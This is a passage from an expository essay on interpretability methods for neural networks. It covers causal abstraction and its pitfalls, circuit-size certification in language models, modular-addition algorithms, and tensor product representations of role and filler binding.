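The theorem covers interventions whose values come from real inputs, as in ordinary interchange experiments. It holds roughly because, under the second and third assumptions, a layer's state is enough to identify the base and the source, and some state produces each output the algorithm might require. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore connect each combination of base and source to a state that gives the required answer. The algorithm's structure is then in the map, much as the structure in Davies's grid belonged to the clerk who updated it.

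Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps in practice. One task gave a small network four items and asked whether the first two matched if and only if the last two did. With maps restricted to rotations, the accuracy of the expected algorithms dropped sharply in the third layer. Flexible maps gave nearly perfect accuracy in all three layers, removing the drop that had seemed to show where the network kept the information. They reached over 80 per cent accuracy even on untrained networks.

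They found the same pattern in Pythia, a family of language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm's single internal variable recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet flexible maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect for untrained models. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because they don't solve the task, so the problem occurs in practice in more cases than the theorem proves.

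In the four-item task, no map did better than chance with an algorithm that copies the first item into its internal variable. The researchers attribute this to the maps being too small, since the network did seem to contain the item's identity.

If a method can find the giver's position in a network with random weights, its success on a trained network is very weak evidence about roles. An unrestricted map could make P look like Q, or Q look like P.

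### Does it help to allow only linear maps?

A natural reply is to restrict the map, such as to rotations. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, rotations scored close to perfect only at the end of training, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance. The researchers found this result intuitively encouraging but couldn't justify requiring linear maps in general, because some networks may encode information non-linearly. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear encoding.

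Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can mislead too. They imagine an ordinary English language model and a copy with one extra neuron. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but it has no outgoing connections, so the two models give identical outputs. In both, some direction in the internal vectors controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine that direction with the extra neuron into one coordinate. If we take this coordinate from a sentence about a woman and put it into one about a man, the difference in gender pushes the verb from "is" to "are". The copy then seems to use the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, although it does not.

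The researchers call such a combination a parasite feature and found examples in real models. One was in how Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, handles the carry in two-digit addition. The model correctly answers 91 to 27 + 64, which needs a carry. Replacing its carry information with that from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer to 81. Rotations alone had failed to produce this effect, but rotations followed by a linear mixing of just two coordinates succeeded. When the researchers deleted both coordinates, accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. The model evidently hardly needed them, although networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts. The same carry information could also shift answers by amounts other than ten.

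The trick works on Q. After two passes Q has a total T, a number added *a* and a counter *c*. The mixture *u* = T − 2*a* + 2*c* is 10 − 10 + 6 = 6 on (3, 5) and 4 − 4 + 8 = 8 on (4, 2), which are the totals P would have. Suppose we change *u* in the base run, (3, 5), to its value in the source run, (4, 2), while holding *a* and *c* fixed. T becomes 8 + 10 − 6 = 12, and Q makes its remaining pass and returns 17. P gives the same answer on this test, whereas swapping Q's real total gave 9. The algebra holds for every pair of inputs in which all the numbers are at least 2.

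Q passes a test for P's running total with a simple linear map. A rotation of the three registers couldn't make Q pass, because moving along the mixture would also change *a* and *c*. But whether restricting the map to rotations prevents a pass depends on how the numbers are stored, and a network that kept *u* in one neuron would pass without any map.

A better safeguard is to require the same map at every stage. The mixture that matches P's total is T − *a* + *c* after one pass and T − 3*a* + 3*c* after three, so no single linear formula in the three registers works throughout the run. For P's real total, the same formula works throughout. Standard causal abstraction doesn't require this, since it allows each layer of a network its own map. The requirement might be too strict for a transformer, which could re-encode a variable from one layer to the next without changing its role.

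### Which parts may a map combine?

Another way to exclude the mixture is to forbid maps that combine registers. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) work out what such a rule guarantees when a network's representation is divided into blocks that each encode one concept. A change of coordinates preserves every causal abstraction built on those blocks if it re-encodes each block separately, even if it also moves the block's coordinates elsewhere. Any other change breaks at least one of these abstractions, though it may preserve others.

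Their smallest example has two binary variables. The new coordinates keep the second variable and replace the first with a record of whether the two differ. To set the original first variable to 0, we now have to copy the second coordinate into the first, so an operation that used to set a variable to a fixed value now depends on another variable. The swap of *u* in Q has the same defect, since it sets the total to 8 + 2*a* − 2*c*, which depends on *a* and *c*.

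The theorem takes the blocks as given. For P and Q we know them from the design, because the adding unit reads one register and the step that decides when to stop reads another. We can also replace a value sent to one component without changing it elsewhere. This is called path patching, and Geiger and colleagues treat it as a series of interchange interventions. If we replace the second input with 2 for the adding unit alone, P still returns 15, because its adding unit never receives that input, and Q returns 6. This shows the roles directly. In a trained network, we first have to show that a component does the adding, and components often do several things.

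### New inputs and different purposes

Testing on new inputs catches a map that depends on particular cases, but not one that exploits a regularity in the whole machine. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with none of the same names, its accuracy was low, apparently because it had memorised facts about the first set. But the parasite features in the 2026 paper passed the test on inputs that the search had not used, and the formula for *u* in Q needs no examples.

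Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting several explanations if each lets us predict and control the network. They compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics posit different entities but make the same predictions. After two passes, Q's final answer will be T + *a*(*c* − 2), which can also be written in terms of the mixture as *u* + *c*(*a* − 2). The second formula describes P's way of finishing the sum. The formulas agree for every setting of the registers, so someone who cares only about the final answer from that point on can use either.

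Someone who stops Q after two passes can tell the two descriptions apart, because Q's total register holds 10 with one pass left, not 6 with three left. Which description is correct depends on Q, even if her purpose doesn't require her to know the running total.

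## Do networks trained to the same accuracy differ inside?

We know which register holds the counter in P and Q because someone designed them. Nobody labels the parts of a trained network, and two training runs that reach the same accuracy may end up with different parts doing the same computation. Researchers have found many such differences, but it is harder to tell whether any of them concerns roles and fillers.

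### A pair that outputs can't separate

He and colleagues built their pair of equivalent systems from noisy units that are either on or off. One is a recurrent network of four units. Each unit reads the other three and should come on if an odd number of them are on. It is right between 78 and 85 per cent of the time. The other is a chain, in which each unit after the first copies the one before it and is right about 70 per cent of the time. The input is the starting state of unit 1. The output is read two updates later, from unit 1 in the recurrent network and unit 3 in the chain.

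The recurrent network returns its input because the other units' starting states cancel. In the first update, unit 1 passes its state to units 2, 3 and 4. In the second, unit 1 receives the states of those three units, which together contain three copies of its own starting state and two of every other unit's. Only whether the total is odd matters, so two copies cancel and three have the same effect as one. The chain just passes its input along. He and colleagues set the chain's noise so that the output equals the input 57.8 per cent of the time in both systems, whatever the other units' starting states.

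Someone who sets the input and reads the output after two updates therefore learns nothing about which system she has, even after a million trials. If she records unit 2 after the first update, using a sensor that misreads one time in ten, she can expect to reach odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces that to about four trials.

The two networks are equivalent only at this delay. After one update, the probability that unit 1 is on in the recurrent network can differ by 48 percentage points from the probability that unit 2 is on in the chain. An experimenter who could read outputs at other times would therefore have behavioural evidence that the networks differ.

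He and colleagues chose the pair because the two systems differ in integrated information, a quantity that one theory equates with consciousness. They don't differ in argument order, because a function with one input has no argument order. Their internal steps do combine different numbers of items, three in a parity unit and one in a copying unit. But reordering the parity unit's inputs doesn't change its output, so those inputs have no order either.

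### How much evidence does a claim need?

The figure of 17 comes from a calculation that works for any claim about mechanism. After each trial, we divide the probability of the result under the true mechanism by its probability under a rival, and take the logarithm. These logarithms add up over trials, and their average per trial is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) of the rival from the true mechanism. Outputs contribute zero here because each has the same probability in both systems.

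How much unit 2 contributes depends on the starting state. If units 3 and 4 start out the same, they cancel in the recurrent network, so unit 2 tends to match unit 1 in both systems and contributes only 0.016 on average. If they start out different, unit 2 tends to be the opposite of unit 1 in the recurrent network but still tends to match it in the chain, and it contributes 0.33 on average. The average over an equal mixture of the two kinds of starting state is about 0.17. Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of log 20, or about 3.0, which takes between 17 and 18 trials at 0.17 per trial. An experimenter who used only starting states in which units 3 and 4 differ would need about nine.

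Most claims have more than one rival. "At most three components carry the answer" is false of infinitely many mechanisms, and the experiment has to rule out all of them. He and colleagues define the information distance of a claim as the evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to exclude, when the experimenter divides her trials in the best way:

*D*\* = max<sub>w</sub> inf<sub>θ′</sub> Σ<sub>a</sub> w<sub>a</sub> KL(P<sub>θ</sub><sup>a</sup> ‖ P<sub>θ′</sub><sup>a</sup>)

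Here θ is the true mechanism, θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false, and "inf" is the lowest value they reach or approach. Each *a* is an action the experimenter can take, such as setting certain units and recording others, and w<sub>a</sub> is the share of trials she gives it. P<sub>θ</sub><sup>a</sup> is the probability of each result when she does *a* to the true mechanism.

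Suppose the experimenter wants the probability of asserting a false claim to be at most α. If *D*\* is zero, her probability of asserting the claim when it is true is also at most α, no matter how many trials she runs. If *D*\* is positive, any procedure that is sure to eventually assert the claim when it is true needs at least log(1/α)/*D*\* trials on average. He and colleagues prove that an experimenter who adapts her trials as she learns can approach this minimum as α shrinks. At α = 0.05, their tests of circuits took 3.5 to 19 times as many trials as the minimum.

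They don't discuss argument order, but their measure applies to the earlier examples. Suppose the claim is that a machine uses its second input as the counter, and the only rival is that it uses the first. For experiments that read only final answers, *D*\* is zero. If the experimenter can record the running total after two passes on (3, 5), one trial is enough to tell which is right, because P holds 6 and Q holds 10. *D*\* is zero for any experiment meant to separate subtraction from its converse with the inputs exchanged, since the two descriptions predict the same results. Experiments can therefore establish which number has which role, but not an argument order apart from those roles.

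Recordings can also miss a difference that an intervention reveals. In a parity network with two unrecorded units, recordings of the other units depend only on the product of the two unrecorded units' fidelities (a unit's fidelity measures how much better than chance it does). If one unrecorded unit were reliable and the other noisy, even an unlimited recording of the other units would not show whether the two had been swapped. Setting one of the unrecorded units once can reveal which one is reliable.

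### Thirty networks that track parity

He and colleagues also trained 30 small recurrent networks to read six binary digits and report after each one whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. Each has six hidden units, which carry information from one digit to the next.

The researchers had each network read three digits, replaced some of its hidden units' values with the values they have after a different three digits, and let it read the rest. If the replaced units carry the parity so far, the final answer should match the substituted digits followed by the rest. The researchers tried every set of units on all 512 combinations of digits and recorded, for each network, the size of the smallest set that worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

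All 30 networks could still be running the same algorithm. The test counts the units that hold one variable, the parity so far. A difference in that count is a fairly shallow difference in mechanism, since the same number can take up two registers in one machine and four in another.

The step that updates the parity has two arguments, the parity so far and the next digit. Swapping their values never changes the result, but the network gets the parity from its memory and the digit from outside. This difference is built into the design of all 30 networks, so we can't learn anything more about it from their circuit sizes.

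### Two heads or three

The same method works on language models. A model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". He and colleagues paired each prompt with one that repeats the other name. At the last word, they replaced the outputs of some attention heads with those heads' outputs on the other prompt, and counted the replacement as a success if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer.

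They tested GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 144 heads, and five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. All six are between 98.9 and 99.8 per cent accurate. The table gives the success rates of the best sets among each model's 14 most influential heads. The last column gives the median number of interventions needed to certify, at a 5 per cent error level, that the number of heads in the fourth column is enough.

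| Model | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed for over 90% | Heads needed for over 95% | Interventions to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 | 93,916 |
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 528 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 43,756 |
| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 391 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 72,728 |
| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 656 |

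GPT-2 small clearly differs from the other five models, because its best pair of heads succeeds less than half the time. But OpenAI trained it separately, and the other five scale their attention differently, so the random seed may not be the reason. Comparing those five with one another is fairer. They all need two heads at the 90 per cent threshold. At 95 per cent, some need two and others three, and a gap of about five points in the best pair's success rate is enough to separate them. In one of these models, the number needed at 95 per cent went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while its accuracy hardly changed.

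The last column shows the effect of the information distance. The number of interventions needed grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap between the success rate and the threshold. Certifying three heads for GPT-2 small, where the success rate is half a point above the threshold, therefore takes over 200 times as many interventions as certifying two for seed 81.

Researchers usually skip certification and measure success on a batch of prompts. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this practice still accepted it 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent with 2,000. Small differences in published circuit sizes may therefore be sampling error.

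He and colleagues later tested seven larger models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before running each experiment, they registered their claim about a circuit and the number of interventions they predicted it would take to test. They certified 220 of 223 claims, and 89 per cent of those stayed within the predicted number. Three models from the Qwen2.5 family recall a country's capital with essentially perfect accuracy, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needs exactly two heads, while a smaller one and a larger one each need exactly three. Showing that three heads were enough took 100 interventions in each of those two models, while showing that no pair was enough took about 114,000 in the smaller and 331,000 in the larger.

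Recalling a capital involves only one argument, the country, so there is no order to track. With Mary and John, the model has to track which of them is giving. However, the heads could carry the name to say, the name to avoid, or whether the giver was mentioned first or second. All three change together when the other name is repeated, so the swap succeeds whichever one the heads carry. Whether two models need the same number of heads doesn't show whether they record the roles in the same way.

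### Six ways to check a permutation

Sun and Toneva avoided some of this uncertainty by writing the algorithms themselves. Of their six methods for detecting a rearrangement of 1 to 10, the four that sort the list first differ in what they check next:

- that neighbouring numbers always differ by the same amount;
- that a list sorted downwards gives equal totals when each number is added to its position (10 + 0, 9 + 1 and so on);
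- that numbers paired with the same list in reverse have equal sums;
- that odd and even numbers alternate.

The other two look for repeats, either directly or after replacing each number with a count of the numbers smaller than it.

The networks are all at least 96 per cent accurate, but they are not input-output equivalent. The written procedures also disagree on some lists. Taken literally, the first procedure would accept a list of ten fours, because neighbouring numbers in it always differ by zero.

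Sun and Toneva's similarity score, congruity, compares two networks using altered variants of each. Each round of comparison checks, for each network, whether its internal vectors are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the other network. If *s* is the average number of checks per round, out of two, that meet this condition, the congruity is 1 − |*s* − 1|. It is 0 if the checks always meet the condition and 1 if they meet it half the time.

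The average of 0.01 between sorting and counting networks therefore means that a network's own variant won about 99.5 per cent of the time. The average of 0.43 among the sorting networks means that it won about 78 per cent of the time. Sun and Toneva report 0.43 as the average for the whole four-by-four block of sorting methods. If that block includes each method's comparison with itself, and those comparisons score close to 1, the average for two different sorting methods is only about 0.24.

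These scores show differences in mechanism. Comparing two methods that differed only in whether they sorted upwards or downwards would come closer to testing argument structure, because "smaller than" and "greater than" are converses. The six methods include no such pair. Only the second explicitly sorts downwards, and its later steps also differ from those of the other methods.

Such a pair would be easy to build, because the check for alternating odd and even numbers works just as well on a list that runs from 10 down to 1. But congruity might not separate the two versions, because reversing a list is a linear transformation. If the score compared all positions together, it could be as high as if both lists were sorted in the same order. A high score would also be hard to interpret. If converses are the same relation, both networks would make the same comparisons, but one would put the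 smallest number first and the other would put it last.

Sun and Toneva also applied congruity to the name-completion task in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, while the average between them was 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies in which the Pythia models shared a circuit that differed from GPT-2's. But two of the smaller Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and the researchers don't know why. The method doesn't identify the algorithm a model uses, so a low score could mean either that the families represent the giver differently or that they differ in something unrelated to roles.

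Sun and Toneva also mention a finding that circuits for this task need more components in larger models, even when researchers interpret the circuits in the same way. So a difference between two heads and three is weak evidence even of a different algorithm.

### The clock and the pizza

The best-known claim that training produces different algorithms concerns modular addition. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer did it. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named that method the clock and described a second one, the pizza. The networks in that paper added numbers from 0 to 58 and kept the remainder after dividing by 59.

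Both methods place the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face. The clock method adds the angles of two numbers by multiplying the coordinates of their points. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

The pizza method finds the midpoint between the two points instead. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock again. The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Networks partly compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

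The methods can be distinguished by the scores a network gives to each possible answer *c*. For one circle, the clock's score is cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which makes it smaller when a and b are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues fixed one network's attention to be uniform, and the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores for one circle, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula. As they gave attention more influence, networks with circular representations shifted from pizza to clock, and some in between may have mixed the two.

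Zhong and colleagues also measure gradient symmetricity, which seems to concern argument order directly. It compares how a score responds to a small change in the first number's vector with how it responds to the same change in the second's. Gradient symmetricity was 99.4 per cent for the pizza network and 33.4 per cent for a standard network that they classed as a clock. They describe the clock's gradients as lacking symmetry in argument order.

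However, a low score doesn't mean that the two numbers have different roles. In 3 × 5, adding one to the 3 raises the product by 5, and adding one to the 5 raises it by 3, although swapping the factors doesn't change the product. The clock multiplies coordinates, so its gradients differ for the same reason. A better test would compare the effect of changing the first number in the input (a, b) with the effect of changing the second number in (b, a). For the clock formula, the two effects are identical.

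The pizza method's averaging step resembles the pan in the pebble adder, where both numbers go into one total. So the clock and pizza methods work differently, even if networks use both, but neither gives its numbers an order.

### Discs and doughnuts

Researchers have since questioned whether the two methods are separate. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling of the angle by running every input through that part of the network, but did not explain how that part doubles it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats both methods as versions of one procedure, which resembles finding a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 11 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4, it must be 2. Each group of neurons in a network narrows the answer to a set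 of numbers that are close together on its own circle, and the correct answer is where these sets overlap.

A stronger challenge comes from Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, who argue that the clock doesn't occur naturally in trained networks. They model the input to each neuron in the layer after attention as

cos(θ<sub>a</sub> + φ<sub>L</sub>) + cos(θ<sub>b</sub> + φ<sub>R</sub>)

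where θ<sub>a</sub> and θ<sub>b</sub> are the angles of the two numbers, and φ<sub>L</sub> and φ<sub>R</sub> are shifts that the neuron learned. If the shifts are equal in every neuron, the layer depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle. All the possible sums fill a disc, as in the pizza method. If the shifts are unrelated, the layer keeps the coordinates of both points, which together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

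Across hundreds of trained networks, the supposed clocks and pizzas both had nearly equal shifts. Two dimensions captured over 99 per cent of the variation in one group of neurons, even in a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. A torus appeared in networks with no attention layer that received the two numbers' vectors side by side.

Not all researchers have adopted this account. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends the analysis to modular multiplication, presents the clock and the pizza as two solutions, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes the standard network as using the clock. The low gradient symmetricity of Zhong and colleagues' clock network also needs an explanation. Attention may explain it, since attention acts before the layer in which the disc appears.

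The contrast between a disc and a torus comes closer to a difference in argument structure than the contrast between a clock and a pizza. With 59 numbers, a point on the disc determines the two input numbers but not their order. A point on the torus also determines their order, so a researcher could change the first number there without changing the second.

The torus keeps the two numbers separate, but the later layers use both in the same way, to find the sum, much as the grid of lamps uses its rows and columns. Much of the difference between the networks also comes from their design, because a network that adds the two vectors before doing anything else can't keep them apart. Two networks would differ as P and Q do if, for example, one started from the first number and used the second as a number of steps, and the other did the reverse. None of these accounts of modular addition describes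 such a pair.

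## How can a vector record which item fills which role?

When a network adds two vectors, the sum is the same in either order. This does no harm in modular addition, but if a network represented a sentence only by adding its word vectors, the sum wouldn't record who chased whom. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 0) and the vector for "dogs" is (0, 1). The two nouns add up to (1, 1) in both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", and the verb adds the same vector to each.

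Adding a label for each role doesn't solve the problem. Let (1, 0) also be the vector for the subject role, and (0, 1) the vector for the object role. For "cats chase dogs", cats + subject + dogs + object is (2, 2). For "dogs chase cats", dogs + subject + cats + object is also (2, 2). The sums are the same, so they don't record which label goes with which noun. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

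A network could instead have an independent vector for each pairing, such as one for "cats" as subject and another for "cats" as object. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, consider this unlikely in large language models, which would need a separate vector for every combination of a word and a position. With 10,000 words and 20 positions, that would be 200,000 vectors. What a network had learned about "cats" as a subject also wouldn't carry over to "cats" as an object.

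### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, multiplies each filler by its role before adding. The tensor product of a filler vector **f** and a role vector **r**, written **f** ⊗ **r**, is a grid with a row for each number in **f** and a column for each number in **r**. Each cell holds the product of its row's number and its column's number. The tensor product representation of a whole structure is the sum of the grids for all its pairs:

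Σ<sub>i</sub> **f**<sub>i</sub> ⊗ **r**<sub>i</sub>

With the vectors above, and leaving out the verb, the two sentences now come out differently. (A slash separates the two rows of a grid.)

| Sentence | Subject's grid | Object's grid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | cats ⊗ subject = [1 0 / 0 0] | dogs ⊗ object = [0 0 / 0 1] | [1 0 / 0 1] |
| Dogs chase cats | dogs ⊗ subject = [0 0 / 1 0] | cats ⊗ object = [0 1 / 0 0] | [0 1 / 1 0] |

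To find the subject, we multiply the sum by the subject vector, (1, 0). In each row, we multiply the first number by 1 and the second by 0, then add the results. The first sentence gives (1, 0), which is "cats", and the second gives (0, 1), which is "dogs".

This simple procedure works because the two role vectors are at right angles. Suppose the vector for object were (1, 1) instead. "Cats chase dogs" would then be [1 0 / 1 1], and multiplying by the subject vector would give (1, 1), a mixture of cats and dogs. Multiplying by (1, −1) would still give (1, 0), or "cats", because the product of (1, −1) with the subject vector is 1 and its product with the object vector is 0. Smolensky proves that such a vector exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If subject and object had the same vector, the two sentences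 would have the same grid, so no procedure could recover which item filled which role.

We can also recover a role from its filler. Multiplying the grid for "cats chase dogs" by "cats" along the other side gives (1, 0), the vector for subject. As Smolensky points out, the tensor product treats the two sides of a binding symmetrically. Roles and fillers differ only at the level of whole structures, where a role usually has one filler at a time but a filler can have several roles. In "dogs chase dogs", multiplying by "dogs" gives the sum of the subject and object vectors. So a single grid doesn't show whether its rows or its columns are the roles. The same problem arose for the names and predicates in Evans's language of a hundred sentences.

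The choice of roles matters too. If a network adds the grids for "cats chase dogs" and "foxes chase hens", the result is identical to the sum for "cats chase hens" and "foxes chase dogs", because both sums contain the same two subjects and the same two objects. Smolensky shows this with pairs of letters and observes that roles based on neighbours avoid the confusion. If "cats" fills the role "chaser of dogs" and "foxes" fills the role "chaser of hens", the sum preserves who chases whom.

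The word "chase" can be another filler, in the verb role. Smolensky also considers a format closer to logic, which represents "a is to the left of b" by multiplying three vectors, **left-of** ⊗ **a** ⊗ **b**. The argument places are the second and third positions in the product. He shows that this amounts to binding b to "left of", which gives the role "left of b", and then binding a to that role.

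### Fitting the formula to a trained network

Smolensky began this work as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who had argued that neural networks couldn't represent structure adequately. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that he wanted to establish how a neural system could represent structure and was not concerned with how it might learn to. In 1990 he thought existing learning methods were too weak for networks to learn to represent language on their own.

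McCoy and colleagues ask whether ordinary networks have since learned representations of this kind without anyone building them in. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) calls this the Tensor Product Representation hypothesis and uses it to explain several other interpretability methods. To test it, McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER, which *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) introduced under a different name. It works as follows:

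1. Choose a role scheme and use it to list the filler-role pairs in each input.
2. Give each filler and each role a vector, and compute W(Σ **f**<sub>i</sub> ⊗ **r**<sub>i</sub>) + **b**. The matrix W and the vector **b** turn the grid into a vector of the same size as the network's own encodings.
3. Adjust all the filler and role vectors, W and **b** until the results are as close as possible to the encodings that the network produces.
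4. For inputs that the fitting did not use, put the formula's vector in place of the network's encoding, run the rest of the network, and count how often the entire output is correct.

The matrix W is there because a network might store the same structure in a rotated or stretched form. Unlike distributed alignment search, DISCOVER doesn't use the network's outputs to adjust the fit, so its success in the last step is better evidence about the encodings than a high score from a search trained directly to produce the right answers.

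Many possible encodings cannot be written as a sum of contributions, one for each item in its role. If the roles are positions from the left, such a sum requires the encoding of Q M Z, minus that of Q S, plus that of V S, to equal the encoding of V M Z, because the contributions of Q and S cancel. The design of an ordinary network does not require its encodings to satisfy such equations.

A good fit still doesn't show that the network computes tensor products, since the method describes the finished encodings and not how the network builds them. Several rival ways of binding vectors, such as holographic reduced representations, are also special cases of the formula once W is included, so a good fit doesn't show which one the network uses.

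### Copying, reversing and interleaving

McCoy and colleagues first applied the method to small networks that handle lists of one to six letters. The networks had to copy a list, reverse it, or interleave it by taking letters alternately from its two ends, so that Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. There were four architectures:

- a multi-layer perceptron, which processes the whole list at once;
- a recurrent network, which reads one letter after another;
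- a standard transformer, which keeps a separate vector for each letter;
- a "bottleneck" transformer, whose output stage can read only the vector at the first position, so that one vector has to hold the entire list.

The researchers trained ten networks for each combination of task and architecture, and all learned their tasks almost perfectly. They then tried five role schemes on every network, fitting 600 formulas in total. The table shows the role each scheme assigns to each letter in Q M Z C.

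| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right-to-left | fourth from right | third from right | second from right | last |
| Two-way | first, fourth from right | second, third from right | third, second from right | fourth, last |
| Neighbours | between start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and end |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

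The two-way scheme fitted well in all twelve combinations. In eleven of them, networks given the formula's vectors instead of their own produced the right output on more than 99 per cent of test lists, on average. The average for the twelfth, the bottleneck transformers that reversed lists, was 97.3 per cent. The bag-of-words scheme failed in every case, as expected, because these tasks depend on order. The neighbours scheme did worse than the two-way scheme although it has 729 roles rather than 21, so the number of adjustable vectors doesn't explain the good fits.

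With some exceptions, left-to-right roles suited the copying networks better, right-to-left roles suited the reversing networks better, and neither suited most of the interleaving networks. Networks with different architectures also varied in how well these one-way schemes fitted them, even when they had learned the same task. This variation is closer to a difference in roles between networks that behave alike than a difference in the number of attention heads is.

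However, the success of the two-way scheme doesn't show that a network records positions from both ends, because a richer role scheme fits whatever a poorer one fits. If a network records only positions from the left, the fitting can give the same vector to all two-way roles that share a left-to-right position. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that finding out exactly which roles a network uses would require simplifying the formula until removing anything more made the fit worse. They didn't do this, because they wanted to know whether networks use tensor product structure at all. A poor fit is therefore better evidence than a good fit about which scheme a network uses. Left-to-right roles fitted the reversing recurrent networks poorly, so those networks evidently don't rely on left-to-right positions alone.

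Researchers also have to think of the right role scheme before they can test it. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019) describes a version that learns its own role scheme and can fit networks for which human-made schemes fail. Researchers would then need to interpret the grouping it finds.

### When the order doesn't matter

McCoy and colleagues also trained networks to sort letters into alphabetical order. As with addition, rearranging the input never changes the answer, so a network could ignore the order of its inputs, as the pebble adder ignores the order of its handfuls. This time the bag-of-words scheme fitted all four architectures at least reasonably well. An alphabetical scheme, in which a letter's role is its place in the sorted list, did best for the multi-layer perceptrons and the standard transformers, with accuracies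 of 97.9 and 87.1 per cent. These roles also contain no information about the input order, because they depend only on which letters are in the list.

For most architectures, two-way positions still did better than the bag of words. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks retain some information about order. If so, networks can record an order that makes no difference to their outputs. But some of the improvement may come from length rather than order. A two-way position also encodes the length of the list, since only a four-letter list has a letter that is both first from the left and fourth from the right. A bag of words can reflect length only by adding the same amount for each extra letter.

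### Full stops in language models

A language model has a vector for every token in every layer, so it isn't obvious which vector should encode a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues chose the vector at the full stop, the first point at which the model has processed the entire sentence. They studied seven models, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with freely available parameters.

To check that these vectors contain the sentence, the researchers trained a separate small transformer to reconstruct the preceding words from the full stop's vector alone. It was always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", in all seven models and at all five layers tested. It typically reconstructed over 85 per cent of word lists and over half of the more complex sentences word for word. The researchers then gave it vectors from the fitted formula instead.

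The formula's vectors led to perfect reconstruction of the simple sentences when the roles were subject, verb and object. For lists, two-way positions did about as well as the model's own vectors. A scheme that identified each word by the word before it did much worse, despite having 301 roles to the two-way scheme's 12. By contrast, the earlier *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* found that standard sentence encoders of the time did not seem to learn robust representations of structure.

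The complex sentences included passives, relative clauses and pairs of clauses, so a word's position no longer determined its grammatical role. On these sentences, two-way positions consistently did much better than syntactic roles such as "adjective modifying the object". The small transformer had learned to produce words in order, which could have favoured positional information, so the researchers trained new ones to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence instead. Positions still did best. The vectors at the full stops seem to record mainly word order, from which the small transformer could derive the grammar.

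The small transformer also reconstructed these sentences better from the formula's vectors than from the real ones. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 96 per cent of sentences from the formula's vectors and 71 per cent from the model's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors have a tensor product structure with some noise, and that the formula removes the noise. That would explain the result, but the result also shows that the formula can supply information that is hard to recover from the vectors it imitates. The formula receives the words and their roles directly, so the 96 per cent figure does not measure how much the model's own vectors record.

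None of these experiments shows that a language model uses the structure encoded at full stops, because a newly trained network did all the decoding.

### Replacing the vectors that a model uses

To address that weakness, McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS's own vectors with the formula's and let the model generate its answer. They replaced the vectors at every token in the part of the prompt that varied between examples, and in each of the model's 25 layers. They used six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting what a piece of Python code returns, and three ways of changing a sentence (making it passive, putting it into the present tense and turning it into a question).

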